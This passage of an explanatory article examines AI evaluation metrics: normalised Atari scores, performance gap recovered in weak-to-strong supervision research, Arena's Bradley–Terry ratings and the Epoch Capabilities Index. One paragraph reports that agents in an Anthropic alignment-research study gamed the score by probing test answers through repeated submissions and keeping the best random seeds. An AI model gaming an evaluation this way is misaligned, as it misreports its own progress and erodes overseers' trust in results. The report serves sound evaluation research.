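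Agents' averages have the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) reports means of 949 percent for an agent called DQN and 447 percent for one called PPO, so DQN looks twice as good. Without the highest and lowest quarters of the runs, the means are 189 and 190 percent. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) removed one component from DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, and the mean fell from 1,133 to 595 percent, while the median barely changed, from 164 to 166 percent.

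The geometric mean isn't available as a remedy, because an agent that plays worse than random has a negative score. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* recommends using the world record as the upper reference point and capping each game at 100 percent before averaging. The cap supplies the missing maximum by decree, since an agent gets no credit for beating a record. How far DreamerV3 leads PPO depends on which summary one chooses:

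| Summary across games | DreamerV3 | PPO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, tester = 100% | 830% | 180% | 4.6 |
| Mean, tester = 100% | 3,381% | 892% | 3.8 |
| Mean, record = 100% | 74% | 21% | 3.5 |
| Mean, record = 100%, capped | 38% | 21% | 1.8 |

DreamerV3 is ahead in every row, but the order of two agents with closer scores can depend on the upper reference point. In the 2020 paper's results, Rainbow is ahead of another agent, IQN, on both the median and the mean when the tester is the upper reference point. When the record is used instead, IQN leads with 21 percent to Rainbow's 17 percent.

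Agarwal and colleagues showed in 2021 that chance also played a large part in published rankings. They studied five methods on Atari 100k, which gives an agent two to three hours of play in each of 26 games. They trained each method 100 times per game, while most papers did so only three or five times. They then drew small random samples of those runs to see what a paper with so few runs might have reported. The median scores varied so much between samples that reliable comparisons would have needed 50 to 100 runs.

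They proposed intervals obtained by resampling the runs, along with curves that show the share of runs above each score. On these curves, IQN beats Rainbow from about 200 percent upwards and loses to it below, so which agent looks better depends on the part of the curve that a summary emphasises. They also recommended two summaries that very high scores can't dominate:

- The interquartile mean leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of all runs and averages the rest.
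- The optimality gap is the average shortfall below 100 percent, where a run above 100 percent has a shortfall of zero.

These tools are now common. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) reports the interquartile mean because Breakout, Boxing and Krull are easy for agents, and high scores on them would inflate a plain mean. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) gives the median, both means and the optimality gap, all with 95 percent intervals. *From Observations to Events* (2026) adds the curves and the probability that one method beats another on a randomly chosen game.

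Outside Atari, the upper reference point varies more. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026), which tests agents on physical equipment, uses either an average human or the best human, depending on the purpose of the comparison. *ANO* (2026) uses the 2015 human scores for Atari but an older learning algorithm for simulated robots, so an agent that scores 100 percent on the robot tasks has matched that algorithm.

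### Performance gap recovered

Safety researchers use a gap fraction to study how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small model stands in for the people and a large one for the system. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the procedure, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023:

1. Train the small model on correct answers. Its test score is the weak performance.
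2. Train the large model on the small model's answers, mistakes included. Its test score is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its test score is the strong ceiling.

Performance gap recovered, or PGR, is then

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

If the small model gets 60 percent of test questions right, the strong ceiling is 80 percent, and the large model trained by the small one gets 75 percent, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the large model did no better than its teacher. The strong ceiling is the score that one way of training happened to produce, so a better method could push the PGR above 1.

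Anthropic has used PGR to measure how well AI agents do alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested whether a small and a larger open Qwen model could tell which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours and costing about $18,000.

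The agents' method improved on the weak teacher 4.2 times as much as the researchers' method did. The strong ceiling cancels from that ratio, so an error in measuring the ceiling wouldn't change it. A ratio of the remaining gaps would be far more sensitive to such an error. The researchers left 77 percent of the gap and the agents 3 percent, a factor of about 26. If the true gap were 5 percent wider than measured, the agents would have left nearly 8 percent and the factor would be about 10.

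Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also worked on other tasks, with a PGR of 0.94 for checking mathematics and 0.47 for checking code. Their second-best method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made coding results worse. Each task has its own gap, so a PGR twice as high doesn't mean the best method added twice as many points in mathematics as in coding. If the gaps were 10 points in mathematics and 30 in coding, the method would have added 9.4 points in mathematics and 14.1 in coding.

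When Anthropic tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the score improved by only half a point, which Wen and colleagues say is within the noise. They suspect this was partly due to their set-up, which used only a simple way of drawing out the model's preferences. Reporting the result in points was a good choice, because if the gap had been 2 points, half a point would have been a PGR of 0.25, slightly above the human researchers' result on the small models.

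A PGR can also reveal a test's answers. Wen and colleagues let the agents submit predictions as often as they liked and returned a PGR for each submission. If a test has 1,000 questions and the gap is 20 points, one more correct answer raises the PGR by 0.005, so an agent could change a single answer and see from the PGR whether the change was right. Some agents did this with the five answers they were least sure of. Others trained with many random seeds and kept the best result, which would inflate a PGR even if no method had improved. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected, but the results on new tasks are better evidence than the PGR of 0.97.

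### When the gap is small

Wen and colleagues chose their two models partly because the gap between them was substantial. When the gap is small, a minor error in either reference point can change the percentage greatly. The table compares a gap of 2 points with a gap of 20. The lower reference point is 60 in both cases, and the system's score is 61.5 in the first and 75 in the second.

| Error in the upper reference point | Gap of 2 points | Gap of 20 points |
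|---|---|---|
| None | 75% (upper point 62) | 75% (upper point 80) |
| 1 point too low | 150% | 79% |
| 2 points too low | undefined | 83% |
| 2.5 points too low | −300% | 86% |

If g is the true gap and e is the error in the upper reference point, the error multiplies the gap fraction by g / (g + e), so its effect depends on its size relative to the gap. An error in the lower reference point changes both the top and the bottom of the fraction. If the evaluator measures the lower point as 61 instead of 60, the 75 percent in the first case becomes 50 percent.

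Errors of a point or two are common. On a test of 1,000 questions, a model that gets about 60 percent right has a 95 percent margin of error of about 3 points. Giving all the models the same questions removes part of this error, but retraining a model with a different random seed can also change its score.

The upper reference point can fall below the lower one. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid when the weak model beats the strong ceiling, and for one pair of models it omits the PGR on two of four tests. Some Atari papers, including *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026), divide by the absolute value of the gap. Better agents then still get higher percentages, but an upper reference point that is below the lower one scores −100 percent instead of 100. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement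 Learning* (2018) caps an agent's shortfall at 100 percent to handle games where the tester did worse than random play. In those games, an agent that beats both the tester and random play still gets a 100 percent shortfall, the same as an agent that played at random.

The simplest remedy is to report the raw scores of the system and both reference points. Readers can then see how wide the gap is and recalculate the fraction with a different reference point. *Reliability-Aware Alignment* reports accuracy next to performance gap recovered (PGR). The accuracy figures matter on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, because one of the paper's strong ceilings, the upper reference point, is 12.6 percent. A student model could recover the entire gap and still get about seven of every eight problems wrong. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) found that differences in PGR between weak models weren't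 informative and used test accuracy in its main results.

Evaluators can also calculate intervals for the reference points and include that uncertainty in the fraction. Suppose the 2-point gap has a 95 percent interval from 0 to 4 points. Even if the system's gain of 1.5 points were exact, the gap fraction could be 37.5 percent or any higher value. The intervals now common in Atari research leave out this source of error, because researchers resample the agent's runs but treat the reference scores as exact. Yet Toromanoff and colleagues measured random play in Assault at 283.5 points, compared with 222.4 in the 2015 scores. Using the higher figure would raise DreamerV3's result from 4,963 percent to 5,611 percent.

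A third remedy is to drop tests on which the gap is tiny, because even one can distort an average. If nine tests have gap fractions of 50 percent and a tenth has 1,500 percent because its gap is almost zero, the mean is 195 percent. But dropping tests introduces its own bias. Suppose the true gap is 2 points on every test, the system always gains 1.5 points, and the measured gap is equally likely to be 1 or 3 points. The measured fractions are then 150 and 50 percent, which average 100 percent, although the true fraction is 75 percent. An evaluator who drops every test with a measured gap below 2 points keeps only the overestimated gaps and reports 50 percent.

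Choosing the tests with one set of measurements and calculating the fractions with another avoids selecting for overestimated gaps. Alternatively, dividing the total gain by the total gap gives the correct answer in this example, (1.5 + 1.5) / (1 + 3) = 75 percent, without dropping any tests. But this method gives the most weight to tests with wide gaps, which may not be the most important ones.

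Dropping tests with narrow gaps can skew an average even when the gaps are measured perfectly, because the remaining tests may be of a different kind. A PGR averaged only over wide gaps describes tasks on which the large model is far better than its teacher, and weak supervision may work better or worse on those tasks than on others. *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticizes the use of the interquartile mean in Atari for a similar reason. Nearly all runs of Boxing, Crazy Climber and Krull score in the top quarter, and runs of some other games fall just as regularly in the bottom quarter, so the mean leaves out the same games every time. Of the 13 Atari 100k games that the paper classes as better for humans, seven are shooters, compared with two of the 13 that it classes as better for agents. An agent could become much worse at its weakest games without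 any change in its interquartile mean.

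## Ratings from head-to-head comparisons

When two systems compete directly, evaluators can compare them without a maximum score or a pair of outside reference points. Chess organisations turn the results of games into Elo ratings, and the best-known AI leaderboard publishes ratings on the same kind of scale. Dividing one of these ratings by another is meaningless, but a short formula converts them into strengths that can be divided.

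### From votes to ratings

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is a public website where anyone can compare AI models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, a paper on how its voters' standards have risen, describes the procedure. A visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models chosen by the site. The visitor votes for A, B, "tie" or "both are bad", then learns the models' names. Votes cast when the models' names are visible don't affect the ratings, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

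The site originally used Elo ratings, which change after every game. It now fits the Bradley–Terry model, published by two statisticians in 1952, to all the votes at once. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, say they switched because this gives better statistical estimates. The model assigns each competitor a strength s, which is a positive number, and predicts that

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

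If i has a strength of 3 and j has a strength of 1, i should win three-quarters of their contests. Dividing the probability that i wins by the probability that j wins gives the odds:

P(i beats j) / P(j beats i) = s_i / s_j

A computer searches for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. These strengths can be used to compare models that have never been compared directly, because odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. If A beats B in 64 percent of votes and B beats C in 64 percent, the odds of winning are 1.78 to 1 in each pairing. The predicted odds of A beating C are then 1.78 × 1.78 = 3.16 to 1, which means A should win 76 percent of votes.

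Strengths can differ by large factors, so leaderboards usually publish a logarithm instead:

R = 400 log₁₀(s) + C

C is a constant that the leaderboard's makers choose. Subtracting one rating from another removes it:

R_i − R_j = 400 log₁₀(s_i / s_j)

s_i / s_j = 10^((R_i − R_j) / 400)

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i) / 400))

The predicted odds that one model beats another depend only on the difference between their ratings. A model rated 1,500 looks 7 percent better than one rated 1,400. Subtracting 1,000 from every rating changes these to 500 and 400, which makes the first model look 25 percent better, but its predicted odds of winning are still 10^(100/400), or 1.78 to 1.

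Ratings are therefore on an interval scale. The 400 is a convention too, and replacing it with 800 would double every gap without changing any odds. Strengths are on a ratio scale, since multiplying all of them by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged. A model with twice the strength of another has twice the odds of beating any given opponent and a rating about 120 points higher.

On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) listed 427 text models, with ratings based on about 9.2 million votes. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with a rating of 1,527. The table compares it with four other models.

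| Opponent | Rating | Carbon's rating is higher by | Carbon's odds of winning | Carbon's share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 | 0.5% | 1.04 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 | 1.3% | 1.12 | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,436 | 6.3% | 1.69 | 63% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 1,305 | 17% | 3.59 | 78% |

The third column is meaningless, and the last two show what the ratings predict. Carbon is about 3.6 times as strong as Granite, a small model from IBM, but less than twice as strong as DeepSeek-V4-Flash. If two models are equal, doubling one's strength doubles its odds of winning but raises its win rate only from 50 to 67 percent.

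Ratings from separate calculations can't be compared without a shared reference point. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a rating of 1,124 in a worked example for the software that calculates the leaderboard. That is 26 percent below Carbon's 1,527, but the example uses a different set of votes and sets its own constant, so the percentage can't be used to compare the two models.

Even within one leaderboard, ratings can't show whether AI as a whole has improved. If every model became twice as strong, the odds between them would stay the same, and so would the votes. They would also stay the same if voters became harder to please but still preferred the same answers.

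### Winning odds and ability

Lewis rejects most ratio claims about AI capability in his essay, but he accepts that Bradley–Terry strengths form a true ratio scale of winning odds. He says he learned this from the philosopher Toby Ord. Zero has a definite meaning on this scale, because a player with zero strength would lose to everyone else.

In competitive games, winning odds are also close to what people mean by ability, so Lewis's second inference, from what a test measures to what people care about, is unusually safe. But most uses of AI are not contests against another AI. If one model beats another 99.9 percent of the time in programming contests, its odds are about 1,000 to 1, but Lewis denies that this makes it 1,000 times better at programming. A small but reliable advantage is enough to win nearly every contest. A sprinter who always runs 100 metres in 9.9 seconds will win every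 race against one who always takes 10 seconds, although the difference in speed is about 1 percent.

Lewis doubts that winning odds fully capture ability even in chess. The best chess engines would never lose to a human, however many games they played, yet people hesitate to call them infinitely better. Engines find moves that no human would, but Lewis thinks their perfect record comes more from never making a clear mistake. Avoiding mistakes is an important part of chess, but perhaps far from all of it. Engines also draw so often against each other that tournament organisers start their games from unbalanced positions. The results then depend partly on how well an engine plays positions it would never have reached on its own.

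The rules of a contest also affect the odds. A player who wins 64 percent of single games against a rival wins 75 percent of matches played to three wins. The odds rise from 1.78 to about 3, although neither player has improved. The choice of prompts can have a similar effect when chatbots are compared. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes an "expert" category, containing the most demanding 5.5 percent of prompts, that separates models more sharply, so a strength ratio from the general leaderboard need not hold there.

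### Undefeated systems and unconnected groups

The Bradley–Terry model gives no finite strength estimate for a system that has never lost. Suppose an engine has won all 100 of its games against an opponent of strength 1. If the engine's strength is s, the probability of this record is (s / (s + 1))^100, which keeps rising as s grows, so no finite value fits best. If the engine had lost one of the 100 games, the estimate would be 99, equivalent to a lead of about 800 rating points.

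Analysts often avoid infinite estimates by adding imaginary results. After the engine's 100 straight wins, adding half a win for each side makes its estimated strength 100.5 / 0.5 = 201 times its opponent's. Adding a whole win for each side makes it 101 times, so the ratio depends on a choice that has nothing to do with chess. A lower limit is easier to defend. By the usual 95 percent standard, 100 straight wins rule out a win rate below about 97 percent, so the engine's odds of winning are at least about 33 to 1.

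The ratio of two systems' strengths is also undefined when no chain of contests connects them. If the models in one group have played only each other, multiplying all their strengths by 10 changes none of the predictions for games that took place. Each group's strengths therefore have their own arbitrary scale, and the ratings don't show how a model in one group compares with a model in the other.

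Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) raise this problem in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a critique of Arena. They found that the site had nearly stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. They argue that such removals can break the links between models and make the ratings unreliable. According to Arena's changelog, votes involving removed models still count towards the ratings of the others, which should preserve many links. But a retired model gets no new votes against its successors, so comparing them relies on the models in between.

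### Circles, ties and changing voters

Preferences can be circular. Suppose A beats B in 60 percent of votes, B beats C in 60 percent, and C beats A in 60 percent. No set of strengths can reproduce this pattern, because each of the three would have to be stronger than itself. With equal numbers of votes for each pair, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same strength and predicts 50 percent for every pairing. Every strength ratio is therefore 1, although the actual odds in each pairing are 1.5.

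When votes don't fit the statistical model exactly, the ratings also depend on which pairs meet most often. Chiang and colleagues weight each vote in inverse proportion to how often the site shows that pair, so that the ratings approximate those from a tournament in which all pairs meet equally often. Even with this weighting, an AI model's strength is an average over its opponents.

The basic model doesn't allow for ties, so the analyst needs a rule for them. Suppose A wins 40 of 100 votes, B wins 20, and the other 40 are ties.

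| Treatment of ties | A's strength divided by B's | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 2.00 | 120 points |
| Count each as half a win for both | 1.50 | 70 points |
| Use an extended model that predicts ties | 1.63 | 85 points |

Rao and Kupper's extended model (1967) predicts a win only when one side is sufficiently far ahead. For the same votes, "twice as strong" is correct under the first rule and wrong under the other two. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) questions the usual practice of treating a tie between chatbots like a draw in chess. A chess draw suggests that the players are well matched, but two chatbots may tie because the prompt was easy enough for both to get right.

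The odds also depend on who votes and on which prompts. Suppose programmers prefer A to B in 80 percent of votes and everyone else prefers A in 40 percent. If programmers cast half the votes, A wins 60 percent and is 1.5 times as strong as B. If they cast a quarter, A wins 50 percent and the two are equally strong.

Arena's mix of prompts changed in May 2026, when it began counting votes from one-model chats that it had turned into comparisons. These chats contain more coding and more long or difficult prompts, and Arena warned that scores might shift slightly. It also found that voters in these chats favoured the answer on the left, and that models from the same company as the earlier answers had an advantage. Arena added terms to its calculation to remove both effects.

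### Style and tone

A similar adjustment addresses the complaint that voters reward attractive answers rather than good ones. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add differences in style to the Bradley–Terry model:

log odds that i beats j = log s_i − log s_j + g × (style difference)

The computer estimates g from the votes along with the strengths. For length, the style difference is

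(length of i's answer − length of j's answer) / (sum of the two lengths)

A 520-word answer therefore differs in length from a 500-word one by only 0.02, while a 40-word answer differs from a 20-word one by 0.33. Li and colleagues measured length in tokens, the word fragments that models process, and also counted headings, lists and bold text. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on hard prompts.

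Arena later added emojis and tone, using an AI model to classify each chatbot's tone. It reports that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time and negative ones 78 percent of the time. These win rates correspond to gaps of 100 and 220 points on the rating scale, and the second gap is almost exactly Carbon's lead over Granite.

Tone alone probably doesn't cause gaps that large, because models that sound enthusiastic may also give better answers. Some prompts also call for a particular tone. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54 percent of the time, which Arena attributes to users who ask a chatbot to make fun of them. These win rates also provide a rough check on whether odds multiply as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. Combining the three results predicts that very negative answers beat negative ones 70 percent of the time, close to the actual 65 percent.

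When ratings are adjusted for style, a strength ratio is the odds that one model would beat another if their answers had the same length, formatting and tone. This is useful for judging content but doesn't predict how people will vote on the answers they actually see. Arena appears to adjust its text ratings for style by default. If so, the win rates in the table above are predictions for answers that match in style. The adjustment can also remove real differences in quality. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a step-by-step explanation may make an answer both longer and more accurate, and the votes alone can't separate the effect of length from the effect of accuracy.

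### Private tests and the best of many scores

Singh and colleagues mainly object that Arena let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its release of Llama 4. The researchers disclose that several of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

Choosing the highest of several scores favours lucky ones, even if the models are identical. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

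LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects, correctly, that the gap between the two identical copies was ordinary statistical noise, since their confidence intervals overlapped. But choosing the best score turns such noise into an advantage. The intervals were about 21 points either way. If a company tested 27 identical copies with errors of that size, the best would score about 22 points too high on average. That is slightly more than the gap between first and fifth place on the November leaderboard. It multiplies the odds of winning a comparison by only 1.14.

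The two sides disagree much more about the likely size of the advantage. In the summary of Singh and colleagues' simulation, testing 10 versions gains about 100 points, but in the main text, testing 20 gains only about 50. LMArena replies that these numbers depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. Its own analysis finds a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which would multiply the odds of winning by 1.07, compared with 1.78 for a 100-point gain.

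The gain from luck shrinks as new votes arrive. LMArena also says that it disappears, but if the original votes stay in the data, a model with 3,000 old votes and 2,000 new ones still keeps about 60 percent of it. In September 2025, LMArena began labelling such scores "preliminary" until a model has enough votes from after its release. New votes don't remove the advantage of picking a version that voters actually prefer. LMArena considers this a benefit of testing, while Singh and colleagues worry that companies will tailor models to LMArena's voters instead of improving them generally.

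Singh and colleagues also tested whether training on Arena's data helps. Raising its share of a model's training examples from zero to 70 percent increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. They call this a relative gain of 112 percent. The odds of winning rose by a factor of 3.2, equivalent to about 200 rating points. LMArena objects that the result can't show how much the model would gain with human voters, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge. Singh and colleagues had already noted that ArenaHard's results have a 98.6 percent correlation with Arena's, but a high correlation doesn't mean that a given change in training will raise both ratings by the same amount.

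## The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines existing benchmark scores into one number per model, on a scale with no maximum. Leaderboards based on votes, by contrast, need new comparisons for every new model. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164, according to *Alexander Barry*, Epoch AI's page listing the work of the statistician who runs the index. As with pairwise ratings, the ratio of two ECI scores is meaningless. Gaps between ECI scores are also less certain to be comparable than gaps between pairwise ratings.

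### Joining the benchmarks together

Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to stop being useful within one to three years because the best models solve nearly everything in them. Newer benchmarks are harder, but their scores aren't comparable with scores on the old ones. Suppose model A solves 80 percent of an easy benchmark and model B solves 20 percent of a hard one. These scores alone don't show which model is more capable. But if a third model solved 90 percent of the easy benchmark and 10 percent of the hard one, then A did worse than the third model and B did better, so B is probably more capable than A.

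The index makes many such links at once. Its method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. Every model m has a capability C, and every benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

where σ is the logistic curve. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around the benchmark's difficulty, and it is high when a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard. The table shows two invented benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 150.

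| Model's capability | Score if the slope is 0.1 | Score if the slope is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 27% | 5% |
| 150 | 50% | 50% |
| 160 | 73% | 95% |
| 170 | 88% | 99.8% |

A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that make the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and Epoch AI says the index uses 41 benchmarks. A model needs results on at least four of them to be included. The method resembles item response theory, which exam boards use to place pupils and questions on one scale, but it treats each benchmark as a single question.

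Ho and colleagues chose the logistic curve for simplicity. They expected a benchmark score to rise roughly in line with capability, except where the benchmark is far too easy or far too hard, and an S-shaped curve levels off smoothly at both extremes. The formula doesn't use release dates or training compute, so it doesn't assume any trend over time.

### Setting the zero and the unit

The benchmark scores alone can't fix the numbers on this scale. Suppose someone multiplies every capability and difficulty by a positive number a, adds a constant s to all of them, and divides every slope by a. Then

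(α / a) × [(aC + s) − (aD + s)] = (α / a) × a(C − D) = α(C − D)

Both versions predict the same scores and fit the data equally well, so someone has to choose the zero and the unit. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 had 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI rescaled the results to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 and GPT-5 150, only because these numbers fall in a convenient range.

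GPT-5's score is therefore 15 percent higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on the index but 46 percent higher in the paper. The table compares Epoch's two reference points with two other pairs it could have chosen.

| | 130 and 150 | 30 and 50 | 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 30 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 50 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 66 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5's score is higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by | 15% | 67% | undefined |
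| Astra's score is higher than GPT-5's by | 11% | 32% | 80% |
| Second step divided by first step | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Only the comparison in the last row doesn't depend on the choice. In every column, the step from GPT-5 to Astra is four-fifths as large as the step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

An ECI score is a rescaled gap fraction. It equals 130 plus 20 times the share of the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 that a model covers, which is 180 percent for Astra. An error in measuring either reference model therefore affects every other model's score. Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026 gives a 90 percent interval for every model except these two, whose scores are exact by definition. The intervals tend to be wider for models further from the reference points. GPT-5.1, which scores 149.6, has an interval of about 2 points, while GPT-4 has one of 9 points and the weakest model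 in the table, which scores 54, has one of 39.

Scores can also change when Epoch adds new data, because it fits all the data together. An early table from Epoch AI listed OpenAI's o3 at 144.3, 5.7 points below GPT-5. The September 2026 table lists it at 147.1, which reduces the gap to 2.9 points even though neither model changed. Part of this shift may come from how Epoch combines results for a model's different thinking settings. A comparison of gaps that doesn't depend on the scale's zero and unit can still change with the next update.

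### "14 points a year against 6"

The ratio between two growth rates on the index doesn't depend on Epoch's choice of reference points, because each rate is a difference between scores divided by time. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without this ability. If the reference points were 0 and 1, the rates would be 0.7 and 0.3 a year, and the first would still be 2.3 times the second. The ratio is about 2.2 when calculated from Epoch's unrounded trend lines.

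Those two rates describe two kinds of model, not two separate periods. Epoch fitted the slower line to ten models released from March 2023 to February 2025 and the faster one to thirteen released from September 2024 to June 2026, so the lines overlap for almost six months. The faster line also starts nearly 5 points higher. This jump equals about nine months of progress at the slower rate, and a comparison of the rates alone (14 against 6) leaves it out.

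Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace without separating the two kinds of model. They used a computer to find the date at which one straight line gives way to another, which was April 2024. The frontier rose by 0.352 units a year before that date and by 0.689 units a year afterwards, which is 96 percent faster. Epoch has also described progress since April 2024 as about 90 percent faster. Both percentages are meaningful on an interval scale because the unit cancels when one rate is divided by the other.

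The change may not have been real. Ho and colleagues had decided to count an acceleration as detected only if the rate at least doubled, and their result fell just short. When they ran the method on simulated data in which progress never sped up, it reported an acceleration in 38 percent of cases on average. They recommend treating an acceleration reported by this method as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

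A rate in points per year is hard to interpret without another rate to compare it with. "ECI is growing by 9 percent a year" is a worse way to state growth because the percentage depends on the scale. A gain of 14 points is 9 percent of GPT-5's score of 150, but would be 28 percent of its score of 50 on the second scale in the table. The index has no meaningful doubling time for the same reason.

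Anthropic uses a ratio of growth rates too. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an internal version of the index with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Anthropic splits the trend at an earlier model and divides the slope after it by the slope before it. A ratio above 1 suggests that progress has sped up. Scores on the internal index aren't comparable with public ones, but the slope ratio has no unit, so it can be compared with Epoch's. The two ratios may still differ because they're based on different benchmarks.

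### What a gap of 20 points looks like

Epoch AI advises readers not to interpret a score on its own. It calls the scale linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as a rise from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to the index.

Epoch AI makes a gap concrete by converting it back into benchmark scores. These are actual results from its data for the two reference models on a set of mock competition problems and on the main tiers of FrontierMath.

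| | ECI | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | 7% | 1% |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 87% | 25% |

The same 20 points multiplied the odds of solving a problem by about 89 on the first test and by very roughly 33 on the second, because each benchmark has its own slope. A lead on the index therefore can't be converted into a single figure for how many times as strong one model is as another. In Arena's ratings, by contrast, a given gap should mean the same odds ratio against every opponent.

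Models with the same index score can also perform quite differently on a particular test. In the same data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 nano each scored 139.2 in one of their settings, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 58 percent of the mock competition problems and GPT-5 nano solved 74 percent. For anyone who mainly needs a model for mathematics, the mathematics results are a better guide than the index.

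Epoch also publishes separate indexes for subjects such as mathematics and software engineering. A Math-ECI of 170 means that a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general score of 170. GPT-6 Astra has a record Math-ECI of 170 but scores only 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. Astra ranks first on the general index, but a programmer might reasonably rank it below Claude Fable 5.1.

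Another option is to convert a gap into time. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had reached the level on its cybersecurity index that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Dividing a 7-point gap by 14 points a year to get "half a year" is less reliable, because it assumes steady progress. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks, which would make their lag look shorter than it is.

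### Points and time horizons

When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon. A difference on the index, which is an interval scale, can therefore be converted into a ratio of time horizons, which are on a ratio scale. By that rule, the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 equals four doublings, so GPT-5's time horizon should be about 16 times as long as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

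The rule has its source in a comparison by Ho and colleagues. They fitted a line to the capabilities and the logarithms of the horizons of about 60 percent of the models that METR had tested, and used the rest to check it. The result was

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

where C is capability on the paper's original scale. A doubling needs 0.19 of those units, or about 4.5 ECI points. Capability accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. For the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data, the median was 62 percent, so the combined score usually predicted horizons better than a single benchmark did.

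The conversion rate is rough. The table compares scores from September 2026 with the horizons METR published in January for its original and newer task sets.

| Step | ECI points | Doublings, original tasks | Doublings, newer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 23.8 | 4.7 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5, each doubling of the time horizon corresponded to a rise of 5.1 points on the index with METR's original tasks and 4.0 with the newer ones. Claude Opus 4.5 had a considerably longer horizon than GPT-5 but did not score higher on the index. This is probably because most of METR's tasks involve software. Epoch AI has found that Claude models tend to do better at software engineering, and worse at mathematics, than their general scores suggest.

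Small errors on the index also become large errors in the horizon. Ho and colleagues estimated that the frontier was rising by 0.55 of their units a year, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Over three years, the top of that interval gives about 1.5 times as much progress as the bottom. But their formula converts the bottom into a horizon about 146 times as long, and the top into one about 1,660 times as long. A forecast in points can therefore seem much more certain than a forecast in hours based on the same evidence.

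### The assumption behind the intervals

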